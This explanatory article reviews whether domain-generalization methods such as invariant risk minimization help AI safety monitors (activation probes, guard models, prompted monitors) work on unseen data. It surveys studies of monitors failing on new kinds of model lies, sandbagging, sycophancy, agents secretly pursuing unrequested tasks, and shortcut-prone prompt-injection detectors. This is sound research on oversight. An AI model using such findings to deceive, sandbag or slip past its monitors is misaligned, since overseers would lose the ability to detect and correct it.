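# Which domain-generalization methods from machine learning carry over to safety monitors

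## What is a safety monitor, and what is an unseen domain?

A safety monitor is a classifier that reads an AI system's inputs, outputs or internal activations and flags what may be harmful. Companies run monitors alongside large language models to catch requests for help with weapons or cyberattacks, hidden instructions that hijack an AI agent (prompt injection), and in some cases deception by the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) argues for adding monitors to Google's Gemini models because training a model to refuse harmful requests has not been robust enough on its own.

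Most monitors learn from labelled examples taken from particular sources, such as a public collection of jailbreaks (prompts built to get around a model's refusals), a company's chat logs, or an archive of office email. After deployment, the monitor has to handle other data, such as inputs from a new product, a language missing from the training data, or an attack invented after the developers collected their examples. Machine-learning researchers call each such source of data a domain. Domain generalization is the problem of training a model on several domains so that it works on a domain from which it had no data. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) traces the problem to work from 2011. Much of the research since then has dealt with images. Whether a method helps a safety monitor depends on how well monitoring data fit the method's assumptions.

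### Probes, guard models and prompted models

A probe is a small classifier trained on the internal activations of a language model. As the model processes a text, each of its layers produces a vector of numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word), and the probe takes these vectors as input. In the simplest version, a linear probe, the score of a text $x$ with $n$ tokens is

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top h_j$$

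where $h_j$ is the activation vector at token $j$ and $w$ is a vector of learned weights. Some probes read a single position instead of an average. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, uses the last token of the user's message, where the activations can carry information about everything before it. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so a probe adds little cost. *PGuard* (2026) describes a monitor of this kind from Alibaba that scores every token as the model writes it, with an overhead of 0.8 to 2.3% on a model of 122 billion parameters.

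A guard model is a separate language model fine-tuned to label conversations as safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one trained on more than 1.19 million examples. It takes a task description, a list of harm categories and the conversation as input, and outputs a verdict (safe, controversial or unsafe) and the category of harm. A guard model needs only text, so it can monitor a system whose activations are unavailable, but running a second model on all the traffic adds to the cost.

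The remaining kind is a general-purpose language model that is instructed to act as a monitor but not trained for it. Kramár and colleagues attach the user's text to a fixed detection prompt, send both to a Gemini model and parse the answer. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of how to detect sabotage by AI agents, prompted models read an agent's transcript and give each step a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

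These kinds of monitor overlap. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) are fine-tuned, like a guard model, but they receive a written safety policy along with the content, and developers can change the policy without retraining. OpenAI contrasts this with the usual classifier, which never sees the policy and has to infer it from what the examples labelled unsafe have in common. Domains matter for this inference because unsafe examples from one source also share many features that are irrelevant to safety. OpenAI reports that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality examples can still beat its policy-reading models. Domain-generalization methods change how a classifier is trained, so they apply to probes and guard models, but to a prompted model only once someone fine-tunes it.

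### From a score to a flag

Most monitors produce a numerical score $s(x)$, and an operator sets a threshold $\tau$. The monitor flags $x$ if $s(x) > \tau$. A guard model that answers with a word can also supply a score. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* (Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar, 2026) scores Meta's guard model Llama Guard 3 by the log-probability of "unsafe" minus the log-probability of "safe" when it gives its verdict. *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (2026) does the same with the answers "1" and "0". These differences can take finely spaced values, whereas a score that a model writes out can be too coarse to threshold. In *Telling FIBS*, one model gave the top score of 100 to 1.03% of the harmless steps, so any threshold low enough to flag anything gave a false-alarm rate above 1%.

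Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more harm, and operators balance the two in different ways. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), on monitors for Anthropic's Claude models, sets every threshold so that the monitor refuses 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot use. Kramár and colleagues minimize a weighted sum of error rates in which a false alarm rate on everyday traffic counts ten times as much as a rate of missed attacks, because attacks are very rare. They also study a version with two thresholds, which uses the probe's result if its score is very low or very high and sends everything in between to a prompted language model.

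Two rates describe a monitor at a given threshold: recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, and the false positive rate, the share of harmless cases it flags. Recall at a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, makes monitors comparable by giving each the same budget of false alarms. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one, with ties counting half:

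$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(S^+ = S^-)$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of the harmful example and $S^-$ is the score of the harmless one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

A high AUROC does not guarantee a usable alarm. AUROC averages over all pairs of harmful and harmless examples, while an operator who can tolerate few false alarms cares only about the few harmless examples with the highest scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) describes a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 that caught none of 38 harmful cases at a threshold meant for 5% false alarms. The false alarm rate also depends on whether it is measured per check or per task. If a monitor makes ten independent checks during a harmless task, each with a 5% false positive rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. Establishing a low rate also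 takes a lot of harmless data. By Gao's formula, certifying a 5% limit with 95% confidence requires at least 59 independent harmless cases, and a 0.1% limit requires about 3,000. The guarantee holds only if deployment traffic has the same distribution as those cases.

### Domains, shortcuts and the formal problem

Formally, a domain is a probability distribution $P_e(x, y)$ over inputs $x$ and labels $y$, where $e$ identifies the domain. For a monitor, $x$ might be a prompt or the activations it produces, and $y$ is harmful or harmless. A domain can be a single dataset, language, type of attack or product surface. For instance, Kramár and colleagues train on ordinary traffic from one Google product and test on traffic from another.

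The error of a classifier $f$ in domain $e$ is its expected loss, or risk, $R_e(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_e}[\ell(f(x), y)]$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is. Ordinary training pools the examples from all the training domains and picks the classifier with the lowest average loss on the pool:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\sum_{i=1}^{n_e} \ell\big(f(x_i^e), y_i^e\big)$$

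with $n_e$ examples from domain $e$ and $N$ in all. This is empirical risk minimization (ERM), the baseline for every method in the field. Nothing in the formula depends on which domain an example came from. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, object that pooling and shuffling throw away the one thing that separates stable patterns from accidental ones, namely how the data change from source to source.

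The accidental patterns are shortcuts, features that predict the label in the training domains but not in others. Arjovsky and colleagues use the standard example of an image classifier that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so it can do well by classifying the background, but it then fails on a cow at the beach. Monitors can learn shortcuts too. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) traced the decisions of probes for malicious prompts to trigger words and the way instructions were phrased, so an innocent question about how to "kill" a Python process can raise an alarm.

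Researchers assemble monitoring data in a way that makes shortcuts easy to find. Fomin combined 18 datasets with 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. After he merged two near-identical sources, six of the remaining 17 were entirely malicious and five entirely harmless. When a dataset has only one class, any feature that identifies the dataset, such as a template, a typical length or an email header, also reveals the label.

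In domain generalization, a learner gets labelled data from domains $e = 1, \dots, E$ and must produce a classifier with low risk $R_{E+1}(f)$ in a test domain that supplied no data, labelled or unlabelled. A low average risk on the pooled training data is therefore not enough. Arjovsky and colleagues state a more demanding goal, which is to minimize the largest risk over all the domains that might occur. Test data also can't be used for model selection, the choice of hyperparameters and checkpoints.

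Domain adaptation is an easier problem because the learner has unlabelled inputs from the test domain. A company that has logged a month of traffic from a new product can adapt its monitor to that traffic without labelling any of it, but it has no such logs for an attack that does not yet exist.

Napoli and Borin (2026) state in *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* that an unseen domain must share some structure with the training domains, or there is nothing to transfer. They also require every domain to use the same set of labels, because new labels make a new task. Safety monitoring can fail to meet this second requirement, since two datasets may use the word "unsafe" under different policies. The largest guard model in the Qwen3Guard report, for example, can count "controversial" prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On the ToxicChat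 benchmark, loose mode has the higher F1 score (a single figure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct), at 82.8 against 68.9. On the Aegis benchmark, strict mode scores higher, at 91.4 against 76.0. The people who labelled the two datasets probably used different definitions of "unsafe", and no method that trains on the prompts alone can reconcile labels that follow different rules.

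### Three kinds of shift

Domains can differ in their inputs, in how common each class is, or in how features relate to the label, and the remedy depends on the kind of difference.

With new inputs, $P(x)$ changes while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts averaging more than 900,000 tokens, in which a request for help with a cyberattack sat before, after or among whole code repositories. The request is as harmful there as it is alone, but a probe trained on short prompts has no training examples that look like this.

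When class frequencies change, $P(y)$ changes, but harmful and harmless examples each still look as they did in training. Suppose a monitor has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. On a test set like Fomin's, with 47% malicious prompts, about 99% of its flags are correct. If only one prompt in a thousand is malicious, 100,000 prompts contain 100 attacks. The monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 999 harmless prompts, so only about 8% of its flags are correct. Its recall and AUROC are the same in both cases. By Bayes' rule, a change in class frequencies multiplies the odds of harm by the same factor for every input, so the ranking of inputs stays the same but the threshold needs to change. The class mix in the training data matters for the same reason. The Qwen team found that doubling the proportion of safe examples, from an even split, made the guard model more permissive on borderline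 cases.

The relation between a feature and the label can also change, which is the hardest kind of shift for a monitor to handle. Fomin's example is a classifier that has in effect learned to treat prompts formatted like WildJailbreak (a dataset of jailbreaks) as malicious and texts formatted like emails from the company Enron as benign. If this classifier monitors an assistant that reads a user's inbox, the email format it learned to treat as benign will accompany attacks, because attackers plant their instructions in emails. Moving the threshold does not fix this, because the classifier ranks the inputs wrongly.

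### An example with two features

A small example can quantify that failure. Suppose half of all texts are harmful, and a monitor has two binary features. "Intent" is a cue from the text's meaning, and it agrees with the label in 80% of cases in every domain. "Format" is a cue from the text's layout. It agrees with the label in 95% of cases in domain A and 85% in domain B, but only 10% at deployment, where attackers write plain emails and ordinary users paste in elaborate templates. The two features are independent given the label.

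Suppose the developers pool equal amounts of data from A and B. Format then agrees with the label in 90% of the training examples. Format and intent conflict in 26% of the examples, with format right in 18% of all examples (0.90 × 0.20) and intent right in 8% (0.80 × 0.10). The classifier with the fewest training errors therefore follows format when the two conflict. When they agree, it predicts the label they share, so it always follows format.

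| Rule | Domain A | Domain B | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow format (the result of ERM) | 95% | 85% | 10% |
| Follow intent | 80% | 80% | 80% |

More data from A and B would not change the result, because format is the better rule in both domains and ERM correctly picks the rule with the lowest training error. The resulting monitor's accuracy at deployment is the rate at which format agrees with the label there, and intent is the better rule when that rate is below 80%.

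Having the monitor output scores does not help either. If it outputs the probability of harm estimated from the training data, it gives 97% when both format and intent point to harm, 69% when only format does, 31% when only intent does, and 3% when neither does. These scores have an AUROC of 0.95 on the training domains but 0.15 at deployment, which is far worse than guessing. Intent alone would score 0.80 in both. A cautious operator might flag only the texts where both features point to harm. This catches 72% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones on the training data, but at deployment it catches only 8% and wrongly flags 18%.

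The developers would not have noticed the problem by holding out a whole source, because this only reveals the kinds of shift that already separate the sources they have. In leave-one-dataset-out (LODO) evaluation, which Fomin applies to detectors of malicious prompts, one trains on all the datasets but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each dataset. Here the results would have falsely reassured the developers. A monitor trained on A scores 85% on B, and one trained on B scores 95% on A, because format predicts the label well in both.

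Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the labelled subset of the data where the model does worst, gives more warning if the groups are well chosen. It is 85% when the groups are the two domains, but zero when they are defined by both label and format, because the monitor misses every harmful text in a harmless-looking format. The training data already contains such texts.

The example follows *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021), which reduces an experiment by Arjovsky and colleagues with red and green handwritten digits to two bits. The stable feature is wrong 25% of the time in every domain, while the color is wrong 10% and 20% of the time in the two training domains and 90% of the time in the test domain. ERM relies on the color, so it gets 90% of the test predictions wrong. Its squared-error loss there is 0.985, compared with 0.375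 for the predictor that uses the stable feature and 0.5 for one that ignores its input and always outputs zero.

The training data contain a hint, since format's reliability falls from 95% to 85% between A and B while intent's stays at 80%, but pooling hides this difference. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) tries to use the hint by looking for features on which the same classifier is optimal in every training domain. Group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the largest errors. Domain-adversarial training pushes the model toward features from which a second network cannot identify an example's domain. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training examples, such as the same request in another format, so that the variation in training is closer to the variation between domains.

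## How much accuracy do monitors lose on unseen domains?

In tests from 2025 and 2026, monitors' losses on unfamiliar data ranged from two percentage points to almost all of their ability to detect harm. Detectors of lies and of malicious prompts lost the most, while a guard model for web agents and a probe for high-stakes conversations lost little. The studies use different measures, so their figures can't be compared directly.

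### New kinds of lies

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), working with Anthropic, fine-tuned Google's Gemma-3 models to detect lies and tested them on kinds of lies absent from the training data. A false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false, so the team asked each model a question neutrally, asked it again under some pressure to answer falsely, and looked for a contradiction. OpenAI's GPT-5 then reviewed the candidate lies. The dataset had about 200,000 labelled examples from twelve settings. In some settings, a model posing as a spokesperson denied facts it had stated correctly before. In others, it agreed with a user's mistaken opinion (sycophancy) or hid an ability (sandbagging).

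The detectors read a transcript and answered the question "Did you lie?" with a single letter. Training on half of the lie types raised AUROC on those types from 0.60 to 0.95, but AUROC on the other half reached only 0.70 to 0.75. Most of the gain came from the first 400 examples, and neither longer training nor a wider mix of lies closed the gap. Some detectors transferred between similar settings. One trained on models denying an ability in an ASCII task also worked on models that deliberately played chess badly. But training on factual lies did not help with roleplay, and detectors trained on other lie types almost always missed sandbagging.

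Prompting alone often did as well as fine-tuning. Without fine-tuning, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma-3 scored between 0.46 and 0.80, depending on the type of lie and the wording of the question, and this range includes the fine-tuned detectors' score on new lie types. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B scored 0.98 to 0.99, also without fine-tuning, but it is a much larger model and seems to have judged its own lies rather than Gemma's, so the two models' scores are not directly comparable.

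GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of the labels, so they are not very reliable. But random errors would lower the scores on familiar and unfamiliar lies alike, so they can't explain the gap between 0.95 and 0.75. A more likely cause is that "lying" covers several behaviours with little in common. *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All* reports a similar pattern for probes. A universal deception probe improved AUROC by 0.032, while picking the best probe for each type of deception in hindsight improved it by 0.108.

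Hopkins and colleagues had hoped that more realistic training data would help. Many earlier detectors were trained on off-policy responses, meaning text that the monitored model did not produce spontaneously, and might have learned the wrong features from it. *The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) studied this problem in probes for eight behaviours. The source of the training responses mattered more for some behaviours than for others, but a change of domain reduced performance more, especially for deception probes. The Anthropic result is consistent with this, because its detectors were trained on lies the models themselves had told and still failed on new types of lies.

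### Lies from training instead of prompts

Nearly all lie detectors are trained on models that lie because a prompt pushes them to. A developer would worry more about a model that has learned to lie during training. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the two cases in *Did you lie?*. For prompted lies, they gave models trivia questions the models could answer, with system prompts that encouraged either honesty or lying. For trained-in lies, they fine-tuned 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender or deliberate underperformance at maths. They kept only responses in which the model's written reasoning showed the hidden belief.

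Three of their detectors do not read that reasoning. The Apollo probe learns from activations on factual statements that follow an instruction to be honest or deceptive. The Did-You-Lie probe reads activations as the model answers a follow-up question about whether it lied. The third detector asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the suspect statement and classifies the pattern of answer probabilities. The table gives their median balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on lies and on honest answers) across models.

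| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained-in lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's balanced accuracy fell almost to the 0.5 of random guessing, but its AUROC was 0.75. Much of the loss therefore came from the threshold, which the researchers had set so that the probe flagged 1% of responses to ordinary instructions. A better threshold would recover some of the accuracy, but choosing one requires data from the new domain. Thresholds can also distort results on familiar data. Cooney and colleagues reran an earlier study that had reported at least 96% recall at a 1% false positive rate, and recall was 73.2% after they corrected a discrepancy in the study's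 calibration code.

The researchers trained the detectors afresh for every model, so moving a probe between models did not cause the drop. To test whether fine-tuning did, they also used a system prompt to give ordinary models the gender secret. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions detector did poorly even on these models, which suggests that this style of lie was already too far from their training data. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so fine-tuning is the likelier cause of its drop.

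A prompted model that read the hidden reasoning did best on the trained-in lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The test favoured this model because the researchers had selected cases in which the reasoning revealed the lie.

### Malicious prompts and the style of a dataset

Wang and colleagues, whose probes reacted to trigger words and phrasing, found some of the largest drops in accuracy. They trained probes on seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe learned to separate Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, from one of two sets of harmful requests. The probes were at least 98.8% accurate on new examples from the same datasets, but they caught between 0 and 43% of the requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, two unseen sets that contain only harmful requests.

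Changing the threshold would not have fixed the worst of them. One probe on the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.1 flagged 5.4% of the harmless instructions in another unseen dataset, but only 0.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% of those in AdvBench. It was more than ten times as likely to flag a harmless request as a harmful one.

To find out what the probes had learned, the team had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of requests with harmless words while keeping the sentence structure, so that a request to make a bomb became one to make bread. Probes that had classified at least 98% of the original requests correctly flagged 63 to 92% of the harmless versions. When GPT-4o then rephrased the harmless versions, the probes correctly classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. Both versions were harmless in meaning, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The experiment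 does not include the reverse case, a harmful request rewritten in the style of a harmless dataset, which is what an attacker would try.

A simple classifier that counts words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original datasets. The probes could therefore have reached this accuracy using only these cues, although this does not prove that they did. Other layers and other types of classifier gave similar results.

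The models themselves could identify harmful requests. When asked whether a request was safe, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly for 99.5% of HarmBench, while probes on its activations caught 7.5% or 29%, depending on the training set. Fomin also found a gap between familiar and unseen datasets in a larger collection of prompt attacks.

### Monitors that held up

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) got much better results with the same kind of tool in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Their probes detect conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained the probes entirely on synthetic text from GPT-4o and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical records, red-teaming prompts and tool use by AI agents. The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91, about as good as medium-sized language models prompted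 or fine-tuned for the task, and used roughly a millionth of the compute.

The same probes look weaker when false alarms must be rare. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues therefore recommend using probes as a first filter that passes uncertain cases to a larger model. The test was also easier than deployment would be, because GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, which kept the definition of "high-stakes" the same, and the researchers removed examples that it found ambiguous. Even so, single words could mislead the probe. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency".

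Wiryadi (2026) repeated the test on smaller models and translated the evaluation data into Indonesian, a language absent from the training data. Mean AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic to natural text had lowered AUROC by 6 to 13%, several times as much as the change of language.

*Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) reports the smallest accuracy loss on unseen domains among guard models. Its guard, PolicyGuard-4B, reads a written rule and a list of an AI agent's actions on a website, then decides whether the agent broke the rule. A rule might require the agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes something. The data cover five kinds of site, including shopping, maps and the programming platform GitLab. The team trained the guard on four kinds and tested it on the fifth,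 holding out each kind in turn. Average accuracy was 93.3% on the familiar sites and 90.8% on the unseen one, with losses between 1.9 and 3.4 points.

Label errors may account for some of what remains. When people relabelled 287 of the examples, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so even a perfect monitor might not score much above 90%.

Existing guard models failed at this task. Versions of Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma scored 42 to 58%, roughly what a guard would get by always giving the same answer, since 42% of the examples are violations. These guards had learned to recognize unsafe content, but an agent can break a shop's rules without doing anything unsafe, so both the data and the definition of a violation were new to them. A general-purpose Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.5% when prompted with the rule, without any special training.

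*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) left prompts on some risk topics out of the training data and tested whether the guard still classified them as unsafe. On three of four topics, it did about as well as after full training, but on the fourth, copyright violations, accuracy fell to 62.2%. The experiment doesn't measure false alarms, and the unseen topics come from the same dataset as the training prompts.

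*How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* tests monitors on transcripts of AI agents, some of which secretly pursue a task nobody requested. Fine-tuning on conversations about cyberattacks gave 75% of the improvement that came from fine-tuning on agent transcripts. Chemical-weapons conversations and film reviews, which are further from the target, helped less. Fine-tuning also made the models sometimes ignore a changed instruction when the data resembled what they had been trained on. For example, a model trained to identify harmful requests was then asked whether the user was French, and it kept answering yes when the request was harmful.

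The share of the training gain that carries over to unseen domains allows a rough comparison of three of the fine-tuning studies. It is 75% for the agent transcripts and about 90% for PolicyGuard-4B, given that its base model scored 69% on the main test. For the Anthropic lie detectors, it is at most about 40%, and probably less, since they barely beat prompting on new lie types.

### What separates the good results from the bad

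One difference is whether the input contains the information the monitor needs. PolicyGuard-4B receives both the rule and the actions, so it can check the actions against the rule. The text of a conversation about chest pain is enough to show that the stakes are high. But whether a statement is a lie depends on what the model believes, and a deliberately wrong chess move can look just like an honest mistake.

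Predicting an action before it happens is even harder. In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi placed unsafe openings in a model's response and used probes to predict what the model would do next. The activations predicted the prompt's domain almost perfectly (AUROC 0.999), but the best predictor of behaviour reached only 0.801. Training on one domain and testing on another gave no gain in five of six pairings.

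The probes missed most of the harmful requests that Wang and colleagues used, even though those requests were explicit, so visibility can't be the whole explanation.

The loss also depends on how much the new domain differs from the training data. The five websites in the PolicyGuard data cover different subjects, but the same agent produced the browsing records, the same model drafted the rules, and every action appears in the same short format. A translated conversation also keeps its content and structure. The lie detectors, by contrast, had to work across settings with different formats and different reasons to lie. A measure of distance would be useful to a developer only if it predicted the loss before the test, so it can't be based on whether transfer succeeded. The comparisons here mostly rely on the researchers' judgement of which datasets are similar.

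The third difference is whether the style of the training data reveals the label. Wang and colleagues and McKenzie and colleagues both trained probes on 70-billion-parameter Llama models, but got opposite results when they tested them on outside data. Wang and colleagues took all their harmful training examples from one dataset and all their harmless ones from another. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write both classes in a variety of tones, lengths and languages. GPT-4o's first attempts relied too much on words that revealed the label, so the researchers used a word-counting classifier to find and remove examples it could label from such words.

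The studies also differ in the type of probe and the measure of success, so this comparison alone isn't conclusive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) provides more direct evidence because it changes the style of the text while keeping the task the same. Its deception probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on clean data, but this fell sharply when the style shifted. Probes trained on several styles had an average AUROC of 0.979 to 0.983 on styles they had not seen.

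A probe can also fail even when its training data contain the information it needs. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) trained a probe on deceptive roleplay in Llama-3.1-8B. Its AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider trading datasets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Probes trained directly on those datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95, so the activations contained the signal.

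The researchers then split the activations into principal components, the directions in which the roleplay data vary most. They used labelled examples from each target dataset to choose which components the probe could use, but still fitted its weights to the roleplay data alone. With about 15 components, AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on the harder insider-trading set, and with a similar number it rose from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. Choosing the components that the ordinary probe relied on most gave no such improvement.

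These scores are an upper bound, because a developer facing an unseen domain has no labelled examples from it to guide the choice. Invariant risk minimization is meant to work without such examples.

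## Does invariant risk minimization find features that hold everywhere?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) finds stable features in experiments where the training domains expose a single shortcut and each domain contains both classes. Theory predicts that it fails when there are too few domains for the number of shortcuts, which is probably the usual case in monitoring.

### The objective and its penalty

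Arjovsky and colleagues split a model into a representation $\Phi$, which turns an input into features, and a classifier $w$, which turns the features into a prediction. They look for a representation on which the same classifier is the best possible one in every training domain:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \; \sum_{e=1}^{E} R_e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w \circ \Phi) \;\text{ for every } e$$

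For the usual losses, the constraint requires that among inputs with the same representation value, the share of harmful examples is the same in every domain where that value occurs. In the example with intent and format, inputs with a harmful-looking format have a 95% chance of being harmful in domain A and an 85% chance in domain B, so a representation that keeps only format violates the constraint. Inputs with a harmful-looking intent have an 80% chance in both domains, so a representation that keeps only intent satisfies it. A representation that discards all information about the input also satisfies it, and only the loss term in the objective penalizes that solution.

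This problem has two levels, because checking the constraint means finding the best classifier separately for each domain every time $\Phi$ changes. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a practical version, IRMv1. The representation now outputs the score itself, and the classifier shrinks to a single number $w$ that multiplies every score and stays at 1:

$$\min_{\Phi} \; \sum_{e=1}^{E} \left[ R_e(\Phi) + \lambda \left( \frac{\partial}{\partial w} R_e(w \cdot \Phi)\Big|_{w=1} \right)^{2} \right]$$

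The derivative shows whether the loss in domain $e$ would fall if all the scores there were slightly larger or slightly smaller. It is zero when neither change would reduce the loss. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the derivative counts relative to the ordinary training loss, and $\lambda = 0$ gives ERM.

### The penalty for following format

Suppose a rule gives the score $+a$ when its feature points to harm and $-a$ when it does not, and the feature agrees with the label with probability $p$. With the logistic loss, the derivative is

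$$\frac{\partial R_e}{\partial w}\Big|_{w=1} = a\,\big(\sigma(a) - p\big), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}$$

Format agrees with the label in 90% of the pooled data, so ordinary training on format alone gives $a = \ln 9 \approx 2.197$ and $\sigma(a) = 0.9$. The derivative is $2.197 \times (0.90 - 0.95) = -0.110$ in domain A and $+0.110$ in domain B. The scores are underconfident in A and overconfident in B, and the squared penalty is 0.0121 in each. Training on intent alone gives $a = \ln 4$ and $\sigma(a) = 0.8$. Intent agrees with the label 80% of the time in both domains, so its penalty is zero.

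Intent has the higher training loss, at 0.500 against 0.325, so its objective is lower only if $\lambda$ exceeds $(0.5004 - 0.3251)/0.01207$, or about 14.5. ERM would use both cues, and because that classifier has a lower loss and a smaller penalty, $\lambda$ would have to be even larger for intent to have the lower objective.

| Rule | Average training loss | Average penalty | $\lambda$ above which intent wins | Accuracy at deployment |
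|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format alone | 0.325 | 0.0121 | 14.5 | 10% |
| Both cues, as ERM combines them | 0.252 | 0.0041 | 61 | 10% |
| Intent alone | 0.500 | 0 | | 80% |

A trained model can also settle on a blend of these rules, so format loses its influence gradually as $\lambda$ grows.

The penalty depends on how much the shortcut varies between domains. If format agreed with the label in 92% of cases in A and 88% in B, the first threshold would rise from 14.5 to about 91. If format agreed with the label in 90% of cases in both, the penalty would be zero, and no value of $\lambda$ would remove the shortcut.

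Choosing $\lambda$ is also difficult. A developer who holds out A or B and keeps the value with the best accuracy there will choose zero, because format is the more accurate rule in both. The value that works at deployment has lower accuracy on all the data the developer has.

### Colored MNIST

Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRMv1 on Colored MNIST, which uses red and green digits. They gave digits 0 to 4 one label and digits 5 to 9 the other, then flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so no classifier could exceed 75% accuracy from shape alone. Color was the more reliable cue in training but was usually wrong in the test domain.

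A small neural network trained with ERM had 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain. With IRMv1, it had 70.8% and 66.9%. A network that saw only grayscale images, and so could not use color, had 73.0% in the test domain. IRMv1 came within 6.1 percentage points of that without anyone specifying that color was the shortcut.

This 2019 result made the method well known, but it depended on favourable tuning. Kamath and colleagues point out that Arjovsky and colleagues chose the IRMv1 hyperparameters partly by accuracy in the test domain. When Kamath and colleagues drew hyperparameters at random instead, IRMv1 still had a clearly lower test loss than ERM. But the run with the best value of the IRMv1 objective on the training domains did worse in the test domain than a predictor that always outputs zero.

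Optimization can also fail. *The Missing Invariance Principle Found* (2022) reports that IRMv1, trained with the ordinary penalty, ended with a loss of 0.69 on both training and test data in two versions of Colored MNIST. This is $\ln 2$, the loss of a model that assigns each of the two labels a 50% chance for every image. The network had satisfied the constraint by discarding all information about the image. A different way of enforcing the constraint avoided this collapse in one version, with a test loss of 0.47 against 0.73 for ERM.

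### When shortcuts outnumber domains

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski worked out how many training domains IRM needs in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020). In their model, each input mixes stable features, whose relation to the label never changes, with $d_e$ shortcut features, whose relation to the label differs between domains. They assume unlimited data from each of $E$ training domains, so any failure comes from the objective rather than a small sample. If the mixing is linear, the IRM solution is the best classifier that uses only the stable features if and only if $E > d_e$.

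This happens because several unstable shortcuts can add up to a stable one. Suppose a monitor's data contain two shortcuts, format and length, each with a numerical value and the same random spread. In domain A, format averages +2 for harmful texts and −2 for harmless ones, while length averages +1 and −1. In domain B, the strengths are swapped. Each shortcut varies between domains, but their sum averages +3 and −3 in both, so the same classifier on the sum is optimal in both and the penalty is zero. A third domain in which both shortcuts had strength 2 would show that the sum is unstable, because it would average +4 and −4 there. In general, each domain adds one equation that the weights on the shortcuts must satisfy, so with $d_e$ weights and $E$ domains, a solution exists as long as $E \leq d_e$.

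IRM will use such a combination if it can, because adding the combined shortcut to the stable features lowers the training loss. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that if the combined shortcut is strong enough, a classifier that uses only shortcuts can satisfy the constraint and beat the best stable classifier on the training domains.

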